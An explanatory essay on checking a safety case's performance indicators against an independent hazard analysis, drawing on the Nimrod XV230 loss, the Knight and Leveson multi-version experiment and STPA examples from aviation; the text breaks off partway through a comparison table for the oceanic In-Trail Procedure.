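# Checking a safety case's indicators against an independent hazard analysis

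## What a safety case's indicators cover and what they leave out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the idea to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Companies now write safety cases for railways, cars, nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices and offshore installations, often because regulators require them.

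People write much of a safety case before the system enters service, so it rests on predictions, and some of those will turn out wrong. Operators therefore often attach measurements to the argument and watch them while the system runs. These measurements can reveal problems with what the argument contains, but even a set that covers the whole argument can miss a hazard that nobody wrote down, because that hazard has no measurement attached to it. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case conditions around it, leads to a loss, meaning an outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept, such as a death. Finding an omitted hazard requires a reference analysis, which is a hazard analysis or a register of safety barriers that people drew up without using the argument and can compare with it.

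### Claims and indicators

The argument in a safety case is a tree of claims, which are statements that must hold for the argument to succeed. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The writers break it into narrower claims, and break those down in turn, until the narrowest claims rest directly on evidence such as a test report. They also make assumptions, which they take to be true without proving them.

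*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) gives a small piece of such a tree for a driverless car. One claim is that the car's object detection component meets its safety requirement. Test results support that claim, and so does a separate argument about how engineers designed and built the component. The test results count only if the test cases suit the conditions in which the car will drive and the test platform resembles the real car.

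An indicator is a metric with a threshold, monitored in operation to show whether a claim or assumption still holds. In UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, it is called a safety performance indicator, or SPI. The engineer Philip Koopman and his colleague Aaron Kane worked out the current definition in a blog post, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). An SPI compares a measured quantity with a threshold and uses the result to "condition a claim", that is, to support or falsify one statement in the argument. The values must be measured, not calculated, and the claim fails if they don't meet the threshold. A metric that lacks a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator (KPI). Koopman's example is how smoothly the car takes corners, which passengers care about but which may have nothing to do with crashes.

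For the object detection claim, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count undetected pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the whole fleet. The threshold is 10% above the rate seen in testing, so if the tests showed 20 misses per 1,000 miles, the threshold would be 22. In their example, the test results are comfortably better than the safety requirement, so a fleet that exceeds the threshold may still meet the requirement. Exceeding it starts an assessment of what has gone wrong with the argument, and the operator may rebut the alarm. This links the indicator to the claim more loosely than the UL 4600 definition does, and is probably more practical.

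### Deriving indicators from the argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy wanted to replace the habit of monitoring whatever data happened to be available. Their method examines each claim, piece of evidence, stated context and assumption in the safety case. For each one, the analyst asks whether any event that could foreseeably happen in operation would defeat it, and records the answer as a "challenge claim", for instance that somebody has changed the vehicle since the tests. The analyst then names the counter-evidence that would show that the challenge is true, in this case a vehicle change report. Finally, the analyst decides what to monitor, how to judge it, and what reading triggers a response.

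Their worked example ends with nine such items. Some are measurements in the ordinary sense, like the drift of camera images or the share of images outside the range covered in testing. Others are closer to office procedure: an unapproved software version on a car, or more than six months since a camera's last calibration. Together they form an argument-derived indicator set, the indicators one obtains by going through the claims, assumptions and known objections of a safety case. (Leveson's method, by contrast, starts from the assumptions behind a hazard analysis.)

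This method gives every monitor a stated reason. If a regulator asks why the fleet operator logs camera calibration, the operator can point to the tree. But the analyst always starts from an element that is already in the tree. One of the nine items, incident reports from vehicle operators, could reveal a hazard outside the tree, but only after something has happened on the road. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy mention the discovery of a new hazard as a possible result of the follow-up assessment.

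### Counting coverage

A safety manager with an argument-derived set will want to know how complete it is, and the obvious count is

coverage = claims with an indicator ÷ all claims in the safety case.

Hawkins's 2025 paper uses the example of an infusion pump that gives patients insulin. The hazard log, the developers' running list of hazards, has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. (Hawkins uses "hazard" loosely here; an infection is already a loss.) The argument has one claim for each entry, that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose the manufacturer has indicators for the two blood sugar claims but none for infection. Coverage is then 2/3, or 67%. The infection claim is an unmonitored claim, meaning that it is in the argument but has no indicator, and it lowers the score. Adding an infection indicator would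 raise coverage to 100%.

Some patients, however, react allergically to the materials in such pumps. That hazard is in neither the log nor the argument. It is a missing claim, meaning a hazard or control that a reference analysis lists and the argument never mentions. A control is anything technical, human or organisational that keeps a hazard from arising or from causing a loss. In the example, experience with earlier pumps serves as the reference analysis. The score stays at 100% because the missing claim is not in the denominator. Once Hawkins adds a claim about allergic reactions, coverage falls to 3/4 even though the safety case has improved. A developer could raise the score again by deleting the new claim.

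If a safety case has *n* claims, *m* of them monitored, and is missing *k* more, the count gives *m/n*, but the monitored share of all the claims, including the missing ones, is *m/(n + k)*. The count is too high by a factor of 1 + *k/n*, and nothing in the safety case gives the value of *k*.

The definition of an SPI makes this harder to notice. Koopman explains in his post that, under UL 4600, anything related to safety is in the safety case, and that whatever is not in it is "by definition not related to safety". This is a strict and sensible instruction to include everything that matters to safety when writing the case. But if a finished case omits a hazard, the same rule classifies that hazard as unrelated to safety. In the pump example, a hospital that counts skin reactions among its patients has a metric and could easily set a threshold, but because the safety case contains no claim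 for the metric to condition, the metric is a KPI, like smooth cornering.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) acknowledge the latitude this gives. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, and the creator of the case decides what that means. The standard has two partial remedies. It provides long lists of prompts, or topics to consider, which come from outside the case's creator but are general and do not replace an analysis of the particular vehicle. It also has a clause on using data from outside the SPIs to improve them, so the hospital's count of skin reactions could be used if somebody recognizes that it matters.

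### An argument that the indicators suffice

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) make the fullest attempt to define good coverage, in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They treat "these indicators are enough to keep the safety case valid" as a claim that needs its own argument, break it down into supporting claims, and then challenge that argument. They start from two problems. An indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim it monitors is false, because it catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. A real safety case is also so large that engineers can attach indicators to only part of it.

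Their tree distinguishes lagging indicators, which record events that have already happened, such as collisions, from leading ones, which are supposed to give warning. It has one goal for the set as a whole and three coverage goals beneath it, and each of the four meets a challenge:

| Goal | Challenge |
|---|---|
| The set of indicators is sufficient to deal with gaps in the safety case | The system is too complex, and its surroundings too open and changeable, for any set to detect enough of the ways the case can fail |
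| Lagging indicators capture every incident, loss and near miss at the level of the whole system | Unacceptably many claims may fail while their indicators stay within limits |
| Leading indicators predict losses early enough for staff to react | Nobody can guarantee in advance that the predictions will be good enough |
| Indicators cover all important aspects of the safety case | The case is too big for every branch to get sufficient coverage |

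Seven further challenges concern what happens after an indicator crosses its threshold. For example, the analysis may be too slow, or the response may fail to prevent a loss. Ratiu and colleagues propose extra monitors, called meta-SPIs, to detect when one of the eleven challenges has occurred. They do not claim to have resolved the challenges, and they leave testing the monitors to future work.

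This scheme does not handle missing claims well. The last coverage goal is about aspects of the safety case, so a hazard outside the case does not count against it. The challenge for that goal is about size, which is a problem of unmonitored claims. Only the first challenge covers a hazard that nobody thought of, and it is so broad that an engineer can do little with it. In practice, engineers have to rely on lagging indicators to find such hazards. If the pump's makers watch all injuries to patients, they will see an allergic reaction even if the argument has no claim about allergies, but only after a patient has had one.

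### How claims go missing

The pump shows the most common way a hazard gets left out. Its argument addresses each of the "identified credible hazards", but the hazard analysis had not identified this one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, point out that an argument that works through a list of hazards proves its conclusion only if the list is complete, so they ask for a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the list is complete. Hawkins's pump has such a claim, supported by a defined process, qualified staff, a thorough review and a way for users to report new hazards. The claim is worth having, but if the reporting scheme serves as its indicator, it counts as one monitored claim however many hazards are missing from the log.

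Analysts may also leave out a hazard they have thought of because it seems too unlikely to count as "credible." In Hawkins's example, the developers consider whether a user might modify the pump, decide there is no credible way to do so because their tests show the pump is tamper-proof, and take the objection off the main diagram. Hawkins rightly insists that they keep a record, because the dismissal is now an assumption that somebody could monitor, but the example includes no monitor for it. If developers keep no record, a later reader cannot tell a hazard they rejected from one they never considered.

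Some people who write safety cases already believe the system is safe. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reprints passages from the official review, which found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the failings of the military's safety cases.

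### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of MIT does not consider Nimrod an exception. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and she distrusts such arguments. In her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that one can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether it is or not. People whose goal is to prove safety will look for evidence that proves it and interpret that evidence to fit, which is confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that an argument for safety should not be the basis for certifying anything.

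Much of the field accepts the diagnosis but rejects the conclusion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, dismiss some of the criticisms as resting on false premises but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. However, in a system safety mailing list thread called *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a practitioner saw no systematic bias in assessors who work with safety cases. That is one person's impression, and it concerns the people who check a case, not those who decide what goes into it.

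In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a former North Sea regulator who helped develop the British offshore regime, agrees with Leveson about the bias and says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on a strong regulator to challenge every case. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved hazard identification, in some companies because nobody had examined the operation so systematically before. So writing a safety case can reveal hazards as well as hide them. A regulator who has seen many platforms may well spot an omission, but one who works mainly from the submitted document starts from the same place as the people who wrote it.

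The other answer is to build the criticism into the case. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in current winds, with unexpected wind shear higher up as the defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, record each one, and show how they dealt with it. Hawkins has developers challenge their own argument each time they add a layer, instead of waiting for a reviewer at the end. I see no sign in either proposal of the complacency that undermined the Nimrod safety case.

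Both proposals still depend on somebody thinking of the objection. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, saying that a case loses its standing when there may be doubts "that we do not know about". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method, requires developers to defeat a defeater, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt, but they can do none of these if nobody has raised it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the search for defeaters as laborious and reliant on the judgment and creativity of analysts, who are prone to confirmation bias. After surveying 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues call the handling of defeaters in practice ad hoc, with inconsistent tracking and poor documentation.

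The pump's developers raised two objections to their hazard log. The first was that the log might be incomplete, which anyone could say about any log without identifying a hazard. The second was that pumps of this kind had caused allergic reactions. That objection led directly to a new claim, and it came from knowledge of earlier pumps rather than a closer reading of the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest bringing in such knowledge deliberately by having a different team build a "countercase", an argument that the system is not safe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that a fully independent team may structure its argument so differently that many of its objections are irrelevant to the original.

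## Choosing a reference analysis and keeping it independent

Most safety arguments are based on a hazard analysis, as the insulin pump's was. Checking the indicators against that same analysis is circular, because a hazard the analysts overlooked will be missing from both. The check may still catch a claim that somebody left out when turning the analysis into the argument.

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, show how short that route can be with templates that turn the results of three techniques into claims. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and each important combination becomes a claim that engineers have eliminated it or made it rare enough. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the failure of each component, and each serious failure becomes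 a claim. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for unsafe commands and faulty feedback among people, software and equipment, and each unsafe command becomes a claim. When 18 master's students tried an early version of the templates, four of their six groups could build an argument directly from their own analyses.

In the worked example, the unwanted event is a train leaving with its doors open. One way this can happen is if an optical encoder and the additional infrared sensors all fail, which the argument addresses with a claim about more robust sensors. For simplicity, Gleirscher and Carlan leave out common-cause failures, where one cause disables several components together, though they note that variants of the techniques can cover them. Suppose a real project also left them out, and ice could blind the encoder and the infrared sensors at once. The fault tree would have no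 entry for ice, the argument would have no claim about it, and the indicator set derived from the argument would have no indicator for it, so all three would agree while missing the same cause of failure.

This close link is useful in a safety case because a reader can trace each claim to its origin. It also means that no technique is inherently independent. An STPA used to build the argument is as circular a reference as the fault tree.

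### Separate teams and shared mistakes

The obvious remedy is to have a second team do its own analysis, which works well if the two teams tend to overlook different things. Similarly, in N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

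Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later criticised safety cases.) Students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The experimenters then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests.

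Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Distance between the teams did not help much either. One Virginia version failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine version also failed on all of those. By chance, that pair would be expected to share less than one failure.

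About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers allowed for only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson call this an "incomplete case analysis", and it is about the closest thing in a program to a hazard missing from an analysis. They did not think the specification caused the shared faults. One explanation they give is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them most. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

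Knight and Leveson cautioned that their programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and that their result might not extend to other problems. They concluded that the reliability of multiple versions may be lower than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they again describe the hypothesis as narrow, covering only the statistical independence of version failures. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability levels life-critical software needs.

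The tenfold figure does not carry over to hazard analysis. Nobody has a correct list of hazards to serve as the 28th program did. The students also all worked from one specification, whereas a second hazard team can use different documents and a different method. And a majority vote needs most versions to be right, while a cross-check succeeds if only the reference contains the hazard. However, shared failures can be harder to detect in hazard analysis. Two faulty programs may give different wrong answers, which reveals an error, but comparing two analyses that omit the same hazard does not reveal the omission.

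The explanation probably does carry over. If some hazards are hard for everybody to see, the second team will do worst on the hazards it was hired to find. If the team overlooks 20% of all hazards and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, it will catch 80 of every 100 hazards missing from the argument. If it overlooks 60% of the hazards the first team missed, it will catch only 40. That may still be well worth paying for, but the team's general record will suggest that it catches twice as many of these hazards as it does.

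Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways redundant parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them. The equivalent for a reference analysis is to deliberately separate it from the argument in as many respects as the budget allows.

### What independence consists of

Having different people do the reference analysis protects against the blind spots of particular analysts, such as those that come from never having worked with an earlier model of the system. This costs about as much as a whole new analysis. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at around N times that of one. The same post describes renewed interest in the idea now that language models write programs cheaply. They can also produce hazard lists cheaply, but if both teams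 rely on the same model, the second list is hardly independent of the first.

A reference analysis based on a different model of how accidents happen can find hazards that the first technique cannot express. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that FMEA and similar methods examine components one at a time, so they do not easily reveal unplanned interactions. Each component may behave as intended while the system as a whole is unsafe. Methods that start from the desired behaviour of the whole system are better at finding such cases. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* also advises British military projects to combine complementary techniques because no single one is likely to be enough. Using a second technique requires training, and the two lists of hazards are harder to match because they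 use different vocabularies.

Using different source documents protects against errors in a shared description of the system. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment whose designers tried to get diversity by using three specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so the independence was "syntactic only". A hazard team has much the same problem if it reads the same design description as the people who wrote the argument, even if it uses another method. Maintenance records, incident reports and interviews with operators give the team a different view of the system, though they take time to collect and often contradict each other.

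The team should also not see the argument until it has frozen its own list. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the British armed forces, warns that people easily confine their thinking to what somebody has already written. The team receives the scope, the losses that matter and access to the system, then files a dated list before opening the argument. Anything it thinks of afterwards goes on a separate list. This costs little money, but the team will duplicate some work and choose its own level of detail, the drawback that Bloomfield and Rushby saw in fully independent countercases.

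Finally, the team must have no stake in the result, so that nobody is tempted to leave out or play down an awkward hazard. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases tended to reach the conclusion that the customer or designer wanted. But people with no stake in a system often know little about it, and he was just as scathing about outside consultants who wrote safety cases for aircraft they might never have visited. Operators and maintainers know most about how a system really runs, and because they are the ones who get hurt, they mostly have reason to be candid. A sensible compromise is for an outside leader to control the list of hazards while operators and maintainers supply much of its content.

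Few projects will manage all five. The experiment suggests that changing only the people is a weak form of separation, so I would give up some distance between the teams before giving up a different accident model or fresh documents. Freezing the list takes so little effort that there is no good reason to skip it.

### The Nimrod safety case

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In 2006, one of the aircraft, XV230, was lost over Afghanistan after fuel got into a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay and caught fire on a duct carrying hot air. All 14 people aboard died.

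The official review appeared in October 2009 as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that the safety case did list the catastrophic fire hazard from the duct, as Hazard H73, but that BAE Systems had not assessed it properly. The company left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 among both, and gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader, named Baber in a report by Army Technology, said that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher.

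In Haddon-Cave's account, QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team also failed to properly appoint the Independent Safety Advisor who was meant to audit the safety case.

So the first failure was one of judgement. The Military Aviation Authority sets out the factual errors that made the hazard look smaller than it was:

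- The safety case put a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. There had been 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 there was one a fortnight.
- It described the hot duct as in use only during engine start, when in fact crews used it throughout flight to supply extra air conditioning.
- It relied on insulation around the hot ducts that had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
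- It credited the area with a fire detection and suppression system. The area had neither.

The safety case also omitted the danger of having a valve just ahead of the dry bay. The valve could release fuel during air-to-air refuelling, and the fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep in again. Both had happened in earlier incidents. Haddon-Cave concluded that an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel, so the safety case included the hazard but misjudged it and left out its most likely cause.

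Someone comparing only the names of hazards would have found fire at the duct on both lists and moved on. A reference has to list causes to reveal the valve. It also has to list controls, and somebody has to look for each one on the aircraft, to reveal the missing fire system. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part in writing the safety case, and the Military Aviation Authority believes that input from the operators there would have exposed the mistake about the duct.

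QinetiQ was organisationally independent, since it was a separate company with its own staff, but its task was to approve somebody else's work, which it could do without thinking about the aircraft. Requiring a team to submit its own list of hazards before it reads the argument forces it to think about the system being assessed.

### Which reference to use

The three main candidates are STPA, bow ties and the barrier management practised by Norwegian offshore operators. For STPA, Leveson provides a method for deriving indicators from the assumptions behind the hazard analysis. A bow tie is a diagram with loss of control of a hazard at the centre. Its causes and the preventive barriers are on the left, and its consequences and the mitigating barriers are on the right. A barrier is a control meant to stop or limit a particular accident sequence. Norwegian offshore operators manage their barriers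 continuously, with requirements for how each must perform.

| | STPA with assumption-based indicators | Bow-tie barrier register | Norwegian offshore barrier management |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Losses, hazards, unsafe commands, the scenarios behind them, and assumptions | Causes, barriers and consequences for each hazard | Barriers, the equipment, people and procedures they need, and their required performance |
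| What it can reveal that an argument lacks | Unsafe interactions, late or missing commands, misleading feedback, unstated assumptions | Causes with no barrier, and barriers the argument never mentions | Human and organisational parts of a barrier, performance requirements, conditions that weaken it |
| What it cannot see | How likely a scenario is, the present condition of equipment, anything left off the control diagram | Hazards without a bow tie, and the measures that keep normal operation normal | Accident types outside the facility's risk analysis, and most of normal operation |
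| Documents and skills | Descriptions of who or what controls what, operating procedures, a trained STPA leader, operators | Hazard register, test and maintenance records, someone who can tell a barrier from a general good practice | Risk analyses, performance standards, test results, specialist engineers and offshore staff |
| When to prefer it | New or software-heavy systems, or an argument built from component failures | Established systems with well-known accidents and distinct barriers | Major-accident sites where the doubt is whether barriers still work as intended |

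The table assumes that the argument was built from something other than STPA. Rebstock reports that STPA and related methods are becoming dominant in the industry for analysing complex digital systems, so reviewers will increasingly meet arguments built from STPA. For those arguments, a barrier register is the better reference. If the system has few distinct barriers, a new STPA may still be the best choice, but the team should draw its own diagram of who controls what instead of reusing the existing one.

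Operators often have a suitable register already. Reusing it saves most of the work, and a register that maintenance staff rely on every week may describe the real plant better than anything a new team could write in a month. But somebody may have written the safety case from that same register. Before using it, the reviewer should find out who wrote it, when, and from which workshops and drawings, and should check the argument for citations or copied wording. If the two share an origin, comparing them will only show what was left out in copying. The register and the argument can also be out of date in the same way if nobody updated either after a modification.

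A new analysis is worth commissioning when the hazard register and the safety argument come from the same source, when the system has changed a lot, or when nobody has yet examined how software and people share control. It can cover only part of the system. For example, an operator with a sound register could use it for the known barriers and commission a new STPA of only the automated functions. The rest of the system gets a weaker check, and this should be noted in the record of the comparison.

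### What a reviewer should ask

People who commission a reference analysis need a way to judge its quality as well as its independence. The NRC faces the same problem when a licence applicant submits its own hazard analysis. Rebstock found little published guidance on reviewing such an analysis but plenty on doing one, and suggests inferring the review criteria from the latter. For example, if the handbook for a method calls for a step, the reviewer can ask to see what that step produced. Rebstock also warns that no hazard analysis guarantees a complete set of questions, or correct answers to them.

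The main document written for reviewers is the NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*. It is a basis for future guidance and covers nuclear plants, but much of it applies elsewhere. NRC staff treat weaknesses in engineering organisations, processes and methods as contributory hazards, so the reviewer examines the team and its working methods as well as the list of hazards. They also pay special attention to dependencies. Connections in older equipment were visible as wires and pipes, but those in digital systems are less obvious, and an unrecognised connection can undo the benefit of supposedly separate safety components. An unrecognised connection between two supposedly separate analyses can also undo the benefit of having both.

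For a reference analysis, the NRC's topics turn into questions like these:

- How competent is the team in this method and this kind of system?
- What information did it start from, how good was it, and did the authors of the argument use the same material?
- What did the team assume, and how would anyone notice if an assumption stopped being true?
- How did it look for hidden dependencies, such as shared data, timing or hardware?
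- Did it consider how the organisation's own processes could introduce a hazard?

To check independence, the reviewer should also ask when the team froze its list of hazards, what it added after reading the safety case's argument, and who stood to lose money or reputation if the list turned out to be long.

Even good answers to all of these questions would mostly concern process, and Haddon-Cave found that safety case audits tended to go no further than that. A reviewer should therefore also pick a few hazards and trace each to the physical system. For H73, that would have meant going to the dry bay to look for the fire suppression system.

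## Using STPA to find hazards and controls the argument lacks

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson developed because many accidents do not fit the usual view of one failure leading to another. In STAMP, a loss happens when nothing keeps the system within the limits that safety requires, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. This can happen when a part breaks or even when every part works as specified.

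Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their STPA handbook. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed, and it used sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, perhaps because the landing software was not supposed to be running yet. The software engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

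An argument made up of claims about components could have had good evidence that the sensors, software and engines each met their requirements. The indicators for those claims would have stayed within their thresholds until the crash.

### The control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process through actuators, such as brakes, and sensors show the controller what the process is doing. The controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. For instance, a pilot controls an aircraft, and an air traffic controller controls pilots by giving or refusing clearances.

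Controllers act on a process model, usually called a mental model in people, of what state the process is in, what state it should be in and how it can change. If the model is wrong, a competent pilot or a correctly written program can give a dangerous command. Leveson and Thomas describe how car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill after a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars on a ferry do.

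STPA applies this model to a particular system. For each controller, the analyst asks what information it needs to act safely and how it would get that information. The answers often involve people and connections that do not appear in a list of components.

### From losses to scenarios

STPA has four steps. The handbook illustrates them with the wheel brakes of an airliner, which a braking computer can apply automatically on landing.

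The analysts begin with the losses that the stakeholders want to avoid and work back to hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Brake failure is not a hazard but one cause of that state, and naming it this early makes it easy to overlook the others. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, which the analysts can later divide into more specific ones, such as too little deceleration after landing. The analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft slow down at a given rate within a given time of landing. Some constraints cover what must happen if prevention fails. If two aircraft do get too close, somebody must detect it and act to prevent a collision.

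The comparison with the argument starts with the hazards and safety constraints on the list. The losses set the scope of the comparison, so the STPA analysis and the argument should both already include them.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority go higher up, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, so an arrow from the crew to the braking computer might be labelled "switch off", whichever button or cable carries the command. The analysts give each controller responsibilities that together enforce the safety constraints, then work out what information it needs to fulfil them. For example, the braking computer must release and reapply the brakes in quick pulses if the wheels skid, so it needs a reading of wheel speed to detect a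 skid. The crew must switch the computer off if it malfunctions, so they need some indication that it has.

Each responsibility and each feedback channel goes on the list. These entries can reveal a missing control even when the argument covers the hazard. For instance, an argument might claim that the crew will take over if automatic braking fails, but omit how they would know it had failed. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a problem, such as two controllers that can give the same equipment conflicting commands, or a warning sent to someone with no power to act on it.

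In the third step, the analysts go through every command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action can take four forms, shown here for automatic braking:

- The computer does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it.
- It brakes during a normal take-off.
- It starts braking too late after touchdown.
- It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

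Each entry must include the circumstances, because braking is dangerous during take-off but necessary on landing. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim covers only the types, and an analyst can still miss circumstances in which a command is dangerous. They also tell analysts to record an unsafe control action even if a backup exists. This is especially useful in a cross-check, because the argument may have dismissed the problem on the strength of that same backup.

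For each unsafe control action, the analysts add a constraint on a single controller to the list, such as "the computer must not brake during a normal take-off". They record the unsafe control action beside the constraint as its reason.

The last step produces loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a correct command could fail to take effect. A controller may give a bad command because it has broken down, its decision rules are wrong, another controller gave it a bad command, or its process model is wrong. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels slide over the water without spinning up. The wheel speed reading is too low, so the braking computer treats the aircraft as still in the air and does not brake. In another, the computer gives the right command, but somebody had earlier switched the brakes to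 an alternate mode that bypasses the computer.

The list includes each scenario in full, with the circumstances and the reason for the controller's mistake. Scenarios are the most detailed entries and usually the most numerous, and they give an operator the best idea of what to monitor. Each one references its unsafe control action, which references a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer who finds a gap can immediately see which hazard and loss it involves.

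### Aircraft changing altitude over the ocean

An aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most efficient altitude changes during a long flight. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart over the ocean, where there is little radar coverage, so another aircraft at an altitude in between often blocks a climb or descent to the more efficient altitude. The In-Trail Procedure (ITP) lets a crew climb or descend past that aircraft, called the reference aircraft, with a smaller gap than usual.

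The crew checks a set of criteria using position data that the reference aircraft broadcasts. One acceptable combination is a distance of at least 15 nautical miles and a closing speed of no more than 20 knots. The designers chose these figures so that an aircraft climbing at 300 feet per minute or more would always stay at least 10 nautical miles from the reference aircraft. If the criteria are met, the crew sends a request with the details to the air traffic controller, who checks it but does not measure the distance independently. Once the crew has clearance, it checks the criteria again and then changes altitude.

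The official safety analysis is in DO-312, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2008. The analysts took each action in the procedure and considered what would happen if somebody left it out, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time. Pilots and controllers added to the results in brainstorming sessions. The analysts followed each of these abnormal events forward to its outcome and chose one event along the way as an "operational hazard". They then used fault trees to work out how each operational hazard might arise and how likely it was.

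Working for NASA, a team from MIT and the aerospace company Honeywell applied STPA to the same procedure. They published the comparison in *Safety Assurance in NextGen* (Fleming, Spencer and colleagues, 2012). NextGen is the American programme to modernise air traffic control. DO-312 is a hazard analysis with requirements and assumptions attached, not a safety case, but people write safety cases from documents like it.

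STPA began with five hazards:

- Two controlled aircraft violate the minimum separation.
- An aircraft enters an unsafe region of the atmosphere.
- An aircraft goes out of control.
- An aircraft enters an attitude that could injure passengers.
- An aircraft enters a prohibited area.

DO-312 has six operational hazards, and none of them matches any of these five. They do correspond closely to commands that the MIT team examined in the third step of STPA:

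| DO-312 operational hazard | Treatment in DO-312 | Treatment in STPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The crew interrupts the manoeuvre | Analysed, with less emphasis | Unsafe if the crew breaks off without need |
| 2. The crew carries out a clearance that does not meet the criteria | Main focus | Unsafe control action |
| 3. The controller does not accept the request | No effect on safety | Safe, because the aircraft stays on its original path |
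| 4. The crew rejects a clearance that does not meet the criteria | No effect on safety | Safe, and what the crew should do |
| 5. The crew rejects a clearance that meets the criteria | No effect on safety | Safe, because the aircraft stays on its original path |
| 6. The crew carries out the manoeuvre incorrectly | Main focus | Unsafe control action |

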